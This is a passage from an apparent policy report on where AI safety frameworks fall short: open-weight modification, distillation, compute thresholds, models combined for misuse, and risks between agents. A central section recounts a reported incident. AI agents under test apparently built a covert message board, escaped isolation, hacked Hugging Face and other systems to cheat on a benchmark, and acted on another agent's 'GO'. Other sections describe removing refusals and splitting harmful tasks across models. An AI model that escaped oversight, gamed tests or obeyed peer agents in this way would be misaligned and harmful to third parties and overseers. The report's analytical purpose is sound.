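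When developers lack numbers, they can use *scenario analysis*, in which experts work through a detailed, plausible story and ask what would happen at each point. This suits accumulated harm because the story can begin with a society already under strain. But the experts explore only what they can imagine, and a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on combining stories with numerical estimates, adds that losses from grid failures, engineered diseases and military escalation may follow very different patterns, all of them unknown.

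Bank stress tests are a model for *whole-system exercises*. Regulators describe an imaginary recession in which unemployment rises while house and share prices fall, and check whether each bank would have enough capital left. They combine the shocks because a bank that could survive any one of them might not survive them all at once.

A developer could give two teams of testers the same goal instead of a risk category. The goal might be to keep a simulated city's hospitals without power or reliable information for a week. Only one team would have the model, and people who run real hospitals and grids would defend the city. Comparing the teams' results would show how much the model helped with the whole attack.

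These exercises have limits too. Testers cannot safely carry out every step of a biological attack, so they would need harmless substitutes for some steps. If a team's chance of success is one in 412, as in the five-step example, a developer would need hundreds of runs to expect one success. It should therefore score how far each team gets as well as whether it succeeds. A week-long exercise also cannot show trust or employment declining over ten years. To detect such slow changes, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators track risks across the banking system. A developer could contribute data on how people use its models but could not do the monitoring alone.

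### Choosing which combinations to test

Developers can fairly object that there are too many combinations to check. Twelve risks make 66 pairs, 220 groups of three, and 4,083 combinations of two or more. This count leaves out the many abilities that could contribute to each risk.

Most combinations of risks do not need a test, because their parts have little effect on each other. A developer should test a combination if one part supplies something another part needs or undermines the developer's stated reason for accepting another risk. A team can find many combinations of the second kind by reading the company's own documents. For example, Google argues against costly security for highly manipulative models partly because society can defend itself against manipulation. People defend themselves by checking what they hear, so a model that could also disable news sites and phone networks would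 weaken that argument. Google should therefore test manipulation and cyberattack together. It would have no reason to test chemical weapons alongside military advice unless someone could describe how one would affect the other.

If the list is still too long, the developer can rank the combinations by how much the model helps with the hardest steps and how bad the result would be. It could test the top five for each major model and let an outside reviewer choose a sixth. Five is arbitrary, so the developer should also publish the combinations it considered but did not test, with its reasons.

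This rule works only for connections that someone has noticed. Developers should therefore reserve some testing time for people who have no assigned risk category and can look for unexpected uses of the whole model. The EU's Code already requires open-ended testing, but only as part of analyzing each separate risk.

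## Checking who covers a model after others have modified it

To find out whether anyone has checked a modified model, an auditor has to follow it from one holder to the next.

### From developer to user

Suppose an American developer trains a model, finds that it falls just short of the developer's threshold for biological weapons, and publishes the weights on a hosting website. A small German company downloads them, trains the model further on biology papers to make a laboratory assistant, and uploads the result to the same site. A user downloads the assistant and runs it at home.

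The developer's framework usually applies only at the first step. California's SB 53, as quoted by METR, requires a framework that "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models". Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) covers new or substantially modified models "that we are developing for deployment". Under wording like this, the German assistant falls outside the original developer's framework. The host trained nothing and probably has no safety framework, and the German company probably has none either. The user has only the licence terms, which people often leave out when they upload an altered copy.

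The risk can grow even if nobody in this chain has bad intentions. Fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The German company could therefore publish a model with more knowledge of biology and weaker refusals, having tested only how well it answers customers' questions. If the original developer later fixed a flaw, the fix would reach only the people who chose to install it.

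Tse and colleagues divide people with bad intentions into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the original developer's. An ordinary user doesn't need a professional team's skills, because the team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards already exist.

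They also compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

People can also build on someone else's model by fine-tuning it through the developer's service, without having the weights, or by training a new model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

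| Route | Who holds the weights | What the original developer can still do | Who is in a position to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune | Anyone | Publish warnings and fixes | The modifier |
| Fine-tune through the developer's service | The original developer | Monitor, restrict or withdraw the model | The original developer |
| Distil into a new model | The new model's developer | Close the accounts that collect the outputs | The new model's developer |

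### What developers undertake before releasing weights

Google reassesses a later version of one of its models if the version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better, and if the change could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. It checks for such changes after rounds of further training. This is a good rule because it depends on what the model can do rather than how much work went into changing it. But it applies to versions that Google itself deploys.

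For each critical capability level, Google recommends a minimum level of security for the weights. It can accept less if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". For weapons, cyber and manipulation, it must also judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, and it acknowledges that releasing weights may let people remove those safeguards. Together, these clauses should make it very hard for Google to publish a model that has reached a critical level. However, Google does not explain how it would weigh benefits against risks, so an outsider could not tell whether it had done so properly.

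Meta's rules are more specific. If Meta is considering releasing a model's weights or offering a fine-tuning service, it commits to training the model further in the dangerous domains to estimate the most capable version anyone could produce. It also tests its safeguards against adversaries who can continue the training. Before Meta deploys a model rated High, safeguards must reduce the risk to moderate. Few safeguards could do that once outsiders can retrain the model, so on a strict reading Meta could almost never release the weights of a High model.

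Meta is less strict about small changes to its models, presuming that a "non-material" modification keeps the original model's rating even if it increases abilities in a dangerous area. A model just below a High rating could gain a little from new tools and a little more from fine-tuning, and Meta might test neither change. Meta does require a new report if a model crosses a threshold or changes significantly, but someone has to notice that this has happened.

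In December 2025, METR found that NVIDIA's policy included conditions for halting development, but no capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment. Such a policy doesn't specify how capable a model would have to be for the company to keep its weights private.

Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in late 2025. A year later, its staff co-wrote the document by Tse and colleagues with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers would release the weights of green models, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and hold back red ones. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because a closed model's developer can reduce some of the risk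 with filters and account checks.

This guidance is for developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to anything. It also leaves out loss of control, because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That may be a fair reading, but a downloaded copy would not have the monitoring that OpenAI now runs on its own agents, so an auditor should record the omission.

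### Testing the worst version before release

A developer cannot test every altered copy of its model, but it can make a dangerous one itself and test that. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. OpenAI then made altered versions that refused almost nothing, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

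They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. On four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on unwritten laboratory know-how and scored lower on the other three. It also fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

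The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model scored slightly higher on professional-level puzzles in which players break into a system to find a hidden string, but the gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, neither it nor o3 completed any attack without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, and OpenAI released the weights.

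The study is the best public example of such a test because OpenAI checked both whether the altered model reached a fixed threshold and whether it was more dangerous than the open models people could already download. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead because they did not give the rival models the same extra training. They also acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did, since their training data was limited and included no real-world zero-day exploits, and their software tools were simple.

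Two limits matter especially for coverage. OpenAI did not try to increase gpt-oss's ability to automate AI research, because it judged the model to be far from High in that area. It also did not test for manipulation or any of the other risks that its framework leaves out. The result also becomes less informative over time, because people will keep finding better ways to train and equip a model, and the weights will still be available.

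*A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar but narrower test that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, ran in 2026 before releasing its Inkling models. The company ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI tested for help with weapons and hacking, Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. The company also used fine-tuning to make versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no new help with weapons or hacking and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

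The outside testing covers more kinds of harm than OpenAI's study did, and it is good that it includes sabotage. But the fine-tuning, as the company describes it, removed refusals without trying to make the model better at biology or hacking, so it probably shows less about what a skilled attacker could do. The company also made its decision mainly by comparing the model with those already available, and it set no fixed threshold. It acknowledges that it has not yet published a complete release standard and plans to add conditions for stopping a release.

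Other developers tested their models before release or released them in stages that summer. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026 after assessing it for open release under its framework, Verdict reports. Meta also promised to release an open version of the stronger Muse Spark within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Z.AI, citing the danger of misuse, first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

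Staging gives defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the final version harder to alter. The most promising way to do that is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because people who modify a model can't reactivate knowledge it never acquired. Several studies that Casper and colleagues cite found that this sharply reduced what models knew about biological weapons. OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved several sets of biology-related data, but the model still scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Even a well-filtered model can use dangerous information that a user gives it.

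### Fine-tuning through the developer's own service

If the German company had fine-tuned the model on the developer's servers, the developer would still hold the weights. It could monitor how customers used the laboratory assistant, keep its filters running and close the account if something went wrong. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, and presents it as a stage between ordinary access and open weights. Customers can train on their own data and choose the training method, while the company keeps the power to withdraw the model.

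The service still increases what a malicious customer can do. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning through a developer's service can override safeguards even though the customer never sees the weights. Meta's policy addresses this by requiring the same extra capability training before Meta offers a fine-tuning service as before it publishes weights.

That test takes place once, before the service opens. Thousands of customers may then create their own versions, and the frameworks don't make clear whether each counts as a new version of the developer's model. Google's rule for substantial modifications would work well here if it applied to customers' versions. A developer could run a short automated test on every fine-tuned model and a full assessment on any that came near a threshold. Since the developer holds both the weights and the tests, it has little excuse for leaving these models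 outside its framework.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects answers from one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to produce similar ones. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. It does not inherit the filters and account checks around the teacher, and it learns the teacher's refusals only if its developer trains it on them.

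This is often uncontroversial. Meta used Muse Spark as the teacher for Muse Glimmer, so one company was responsible for both. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in the last phase of Inkling's training.

The dispute is about closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard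 technique, according to a Reuters report from November. Reuters also quoted an American official who considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Both governments are partly right. Distillation is a common method and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. For a coverage check, who tests the student model matters more than who is right about the trade dispute. Only the student's developer can test it before release. If that developer has no framework, the teacher's dangerous abilities may reappear in a model that nobody has assessed, even if the teacher's developer followed its framework perfectly.

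The security rules in frameworks offer little protection against distillation. Google's security levels, for example, concern theft of a model's weights and tampering with them. A company can distil a model without doing either, by collecting the model's outputs through ordinary accounts. Developers can look for customers who send suspiciously large numbers of systematic questions, but frameworks could go further by treating the copying of a dangerous ability as a form of theft and requiring a matching safeguard.

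Distillation can also pass through several companies. If the American accusation is right and applies to Kimi K2.5, some of Inkling's training data derives from a closed American model by way of a Chinese one. No framework requires anyone to trace these origins.

### When the law treats a modifier as a developer

Under the EU's rules, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider, with duties of their own, if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modification meets this threshold if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

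California's SB 53 has no separate test for those who modify an existing model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), and Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the law's duties apply only if the company also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. *SB 53 FAQs* notes that the law treats open and closed developers alike.

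If the original model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the EU's threshold for becoming a provider by modifying it is a third of that, about 1.7 × 10²⁵. If the German company used 10²² operations for its laboratory assistant, or 0.02% of the original amount, it would have to use more than 1,600 times as many to become a provider. In California, the total would rise from 5 × 10²⁵ to 5.001 × 10²⁵, about half the threshold for a frontier model.

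| Original model | Fine-tuning | Share of original | Over the EU line? | Over California's compute line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²² | 0.02% | No | No (5.001 × 10²⁵) |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 40% | Yes | No (7 × 10²⁵) |
| 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2% | No | Yes (1.01 × 10²⁶) |

The last two rows show that the tests can give opposite answers, because the EU measures the size of the change while California counts the total compute, including the original training. Under California's test, even brief fine-tuning of a model that already exceeds 10²⁶ operations produces a model above the threshold. Whether this makes a small modifier a frontier developer is unclear. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, describes a frontier developer as anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, which could be read to include or exclude the modifier. Most small modifiers would avoid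 the heavier duties because of the revenue test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still has to make.

SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did have a test for modifiers. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that a fine-tuned version would have counted as a new model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 30% of the compute for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's threshold of one third, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as many.

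Regulators had good reasons to base thresholds on computing power. A company can estimate it before training begins and check it against its bills, whereas a dangerous ability may take months to measure and experts may disagree about the result. A high threshold also exempts the many small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes. The Carnegie Endowment describes SB 53's thresholds as a way to reach the largest developers and the riskiest models without burdening everyone else.

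But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. The attacker in OpenAI's study is an example. If a processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a budget of $5 million buys 2.5 million hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 7% of the computing power used to train the original model in the example. Someone could spend millions of dollars making a model better at designing weapons and still be far below the EU's threshold. Removing the model's refusals would take much less computing power.

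Some changes need almost no training, such as merging two models, connecting a model to laboratory software or letting it work for longer on each answer. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues notes that capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including using more computing power when the model runs. The amount of training compute can also overstate the danger of a change, because a company could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to teach a model to translate rare languages and become a provider without making the model more dangerous.

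A test for modifiers mostly doesn't cover distillation, because the student is a new model. If training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and training the student took 10²⁵, the student could acquire some of the teacher's most dangerous skills with a tenth of the computing power above which California counts a model as a frontier model.

A better rule would keep the compute test as an automatic trigger and add a second trigger based on the kind of change. It could require anyone who publishes a model after removing its refusals, or after training it in virology or offensive hacking, to test it only for the related danger. This would cover the German laboratory assistant but not a translation tool. It would not work against criminals, who won't file safety reports whatever the threshold. The main protection against them is still the original developer's test before release.

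### Whether open release justifies the gap

Open weights have considerable benefits. A clinic can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt a model to their needs when no large developer would. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and study how models work. Much of what they know about how easily refusals fail comes from open models. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also argues that American open models should be the best in the world.

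Open release also makes it harder for a small group to seize power by keeping the best models to itself, so an auditor shouldn't record it simply as a failure of coverage. But open release makes biological, chemical and cyber attacks harder to prevent.

Supporters of open weights often argue that openness helps defenders too, because more people can find and fix weaknesses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes this argument seriously but concludes that open weights favour attackers, because nobody can recall or oversee the weights after release. Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more probably depends on the danger. A software company can use an open model to find a flaw and send a fix to millions of computers within days. Nobody can distribute a new vaccine that quickly, so developers should be more cautious about biology than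 about hacking.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and hosted fine-tuning already gives customers many of the benefits of open weights. But a clinic that must keep its data on its own computers, or a country that fears an American company could cut off its access, needs the weights themselves.

The case for releasing a model's weights is therefore strong when even its most dangerous modified version stays well below every catastrophic threshold. A developer should show this with a test like OpenAI's, comparing the results with a fixed threshold as well as with rival models, and publish the remaining margin. It should also repeat the test on the released weights as methods for modifying them improve. If the danger had grown, the developer could no longer withdraw the model, but it could warn hospitals, software companies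 and governments.

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. If the lag holds, another developer will be able to publish the weights of a comparable model by the summer of 2027, and that developer may have no threshold at which it would refuse to publish them.

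## Checking for risks that arise between several developers' systems

A model that behaves exactly as it did in its developer's tests can still contribute, together with another company's system, to a disaster that nobody assessed. A user might divide a harmful task among several companies' models. Agents from different companies might interact badly, or one company's system might attack another company. Similar models might also fail at the same time. Developers mention rivals' models in their frameworks, but mainly to decide how strong their own safeguards need to be.

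### Harmful tasks divided among several models

Developers usually test whether a model will give dangerous help by itself, which can miss harm done by combining models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that refuses less can together do harmful work that neither would do alone. The strong model never has to answer a harmful request, so training it to refuse more reliably would not solve the problem.

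In one test, Jones and colleagues tried to get models to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, never succeeded alone, and Meta's Llama 2 70B succeeded about 3% of the time at best. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Some other pairs gained much less. Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% with Claude's help. The researchers also had single models do the work in stages, which helped little and sometimes made the results worse, so the gain came mainly from combining models.

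The study has some weaknesses. GPT-4 judged the results, and another AI model helped write the questions. But the judge would have to have been wrong very often to explain a rise from 3% to 43%. Success tended to increase when either partner was more capable, and today's models are far more capable than those in the study.

Later research has studied a related problem, in which an attacker divides a task to hide its purpose. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this helped attackers less with cybersecurity questions than with biology questions, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a result for one risk applies to another. *Magnet* (2026) describes a way to detect such misuse by linking a user's separate sessions. The method works within a single user ID and assumes that the attacker doesn't spread the work across accounts. Someone who uses two companies'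 models has at least two accounts, and neither company can see the activity in the other's.

Malicious users already combine models from several developers. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes cases that OpenAI found among its own users. A Russian influence operation had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, said that investigators get "just a glimpse" of what such users are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator also used several models. The campaigns that Axios describes did not seem very effective, so these cases show that using several models is normal, but not that it has brought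 anyone close to causing a catastrophe.

In January 2026, *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not mention harmful combinations of models in their frameworks. Anthropic and Google have since revised theirs, but their thresholds still concern what the developer's own model can do. Google's wording could cover combinations, because it tries to test a model with the tools and other additions people are likely to use with it, which could include another company's model. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's rules also encourage developers to consider how someone might misuse a model alongside other agents. But the outside evaluations the rules require happen only at intervals, so they may miss misuse that unfolds slowly.

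A developer can't test its model with every other model, and every company's new releases add more combinations. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep testing after release. To limit the work, a developer could pair its new model with the most capable open-weight model available, since anyone can remove that model's refusals. The developer would compare what each model could do alone with what the two could do together, and repeat the test when a much better open-weight model appeared.

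It is less clear what the developer should do if the pair crosses a threshold. Its own model's help might look harmless, and refusing every harmless-looking question that could serve a harmful purpose would ruin the product. Sharing information about suspicious users is more practical. Anthropic writes in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) that it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". An auditor should ask when Anthropic considers sharing appropriate and how quickly it shares.

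### Agents that deal with other companies' agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, instead of only answering questions. As companies deploy agents, those agents increasingly interact with agents built on other developers' models.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways such encounters can go wrong. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but fail to achieve it together. For instance, two electricity companies' agents trying to prevent a blackout might each send surplus power down lines that the other had just filled. In *conflict*, agents have different goals and harm one another or bystanders in pursuing them. Two armies' agents, for example, might each treat the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. In *collusion*, agents cooperate when people are relying on them not to,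 as when an agent that should report another agent's sabotage helps hide it.

Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination with a small experiment. They trained one language model on American driving conventions and another on Indian ones, then presented both with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Drivers pull over to the right in the United States and to the left in India, so the two models often blocked the road. Models without this training rarely did. Each of the two trained models was following its own country's rules correctly, so testing either one alone would have revealed no fault.

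This is a toy example, and real driving software would know which country it was in. But the same thing could happen in power grids, financial markets and other settings if two developers teach their agents different conventions and nobody tests the agents together.

Safety frameworks cover few of these risks. OpenAI's comes closest, with a Research Category that includes a model's tendency to collude with the models that oversee it. But the overseeing model usually belongs to the same company, and the category does not cover agents that work for different customers and meet on the open internet.

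A developer controls how its own agent responds to an unfamiliar one, even though it controls neither the other company's agent nor the customer who brings the two together. It can test whether its agent obeys instructions from an unknown agent, passes on private information or joins a plan that its user never approved. It can also run its agent in a simulation with rivals' publicly available agents and measure the outcome for everyone. In the electricity example, the important outcome would be whether the power stayed on, and a high score for one company's agent would be little evidence of that.

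### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a popular website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, although nobody had told them to. The fullest summary is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published after an investigation with outside advisers.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse so that it could find out how much they could do. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access, but could install software through an internal server that was connected to the internet. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT‑5.6 Sol caused most of the damage.

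The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent left a file on that server asking other agents for help. The server gradually became a message board, and on 26 May an agent used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using the board. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

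On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had made a new board and were back on the internet.

They then started to look for answers in other companies' systems:

- On 9 July an agent took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. It found no answers there but gained a base for later attacks.
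- On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible online, and shared them with the others.
- On 11 and 12 July agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and took credentials for its databases, code and cloud services.
- From 13 to 19 July agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

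Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, which they had worked out from code published online. But they had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer, so they continued the attack. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

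#### What was missing and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. The company later tried its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The tests also ran without ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, which could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

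OpenAI locked away the research model. According to its August post on pacing development, it also immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restarted the runs one by one under tighter isolation, designed so that a single breach would not give a model access to the internet. It is also training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. Staff now have clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

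The training against false authority responds to how agents dealt with one another during the incident. Agents divided up the work and called themselves a "swarm". One hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

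The incident shows that agents can find one another and start working together even when their developer has tried to keep them apart. All these agents were OpenAI's, so it doesn't show that agents from different developers would cooperate in the same way. But an agent that accepts a stranger's "GO" might also accept one from another company's agent.

#### The incident from the victim's side

Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that it found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. To help analyse its record of more than 17,000 events, it first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers.

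Safeguards that were sensible for each company made it harder to respond to an attack by another company's model, which had few safeguards. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model ready before they need it, but does not treat this as an argument against safeguards. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access. Developers could test how often their safeguards block legitimate security teams and set up emergency access in advance.

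The damage was far below any catastrophic threshold, but an agent that breaks into one company's systems to cheat on a test could also break into a hospital's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly covers this risk. Once a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but the clause doesn't make clear whether a test counts as deployment. Europe's reporting rules may not cover a model that stays inside the company either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

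An auditor should therefore check whether a framework applies to tests as well as releases, and whether the developer promises to warn other companies when one of its systems may have entered theirs. In this case, Hugging Face had to discover the intrusion itself.

A developer can also be attacked with another developer's model. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI. People directed the attack, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold for that kind of misuse. Even if OpenAI follows its own framework perfectly, its security still depends on how well its rivals restrict their models.

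### Similar models that fail in the same way

Buying from several developers to avoid relying on one model helps less if the models share a weakness. Shared weaknesses are quite likely because developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods and sometimes train on the output of one another's models.

Suppose a bank uses one company's agent to make payments and another company's model to check them. The agent makes a dangerous mistake in one task in 1,000, and the checker misses one mistake in 20. If their errors are independent, a dangerous mistake gets through once in 20,000 tasks. If the two models tend to fail on the same cases and the checker misses half of the agent's mistakes, one gets through every 2,000 tasks, which is ten times as often. The checker could still catch 95% of the mistakes in a test that used other kinds.

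The evidence that different developers' systems share weaknesses is mixed. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a paper on conversational AI and domestic abuse, cites research in which the same jailbreaks worked on different companies' systems, but only under some conditions, and their success depended on how the developers had trained their models. The paper also points out that one company's refusal does little good if another company's chatbot will answer.

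In the summer of 2026, around the time of the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had also got out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The causes were not all the same. OpenAI's agents broke through the barriers around them. In the cases that Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The companies seem to have shared a habit of trusting their test environments too much, which is different from several models making the same error on the same day.

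An outside tester could measure shared failure by giving two models the same 1,000 difficult requests. If each model fails on 100 of them and the failures are independent, both should fail on about 10 of the same requests (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). If both fail on 60, using one model to check the other gives much less protection than it would if their failures were independent. The tester needs only ordinary access to the models. A hospital or bank could then choose a backup model that fails on different requests, instead of simply choosing one from a different company.

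### Clauses that tie a developer's safeguards to its rivals

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all allow in different ways for the possibility that a rival will release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the clause applies** | Other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic relies partly on rivals' risks to justify going ahead | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
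| **What it allows** | Google can count the risk added by its own release as low | Anthropic can proceed | OpenAI can reduce the safeguards it requires for that type of risk |
| **What the company must disclose** | Nothing specified in the clause | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected its decision, and what it did to seek regulation | The change, and information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
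| **Further conditions** | The remaining risk must be acceptable | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role | Overall risk must not meaningfully increase |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from Anthropic's board that helps to oversee the company.

Google uses its allowance when deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if other companies protect similar models no better. This reasoning could become circular, because two companies could each judge their security adequate by comparison with the other's without either showing that it would prevent theft.

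Anthropic also makes commitments that could lead it to strengthen its safeguards. If it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay a release.

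GovAI recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protections. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has started from a lower standard than in those two versions and promised to raise it in certain circumstances.

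### How every developer can report that it adds no risk

These clauses depend on marginal risk, the risk one model adds given the models that already exist. The following example shows how relying on marginal risk can go wrong.

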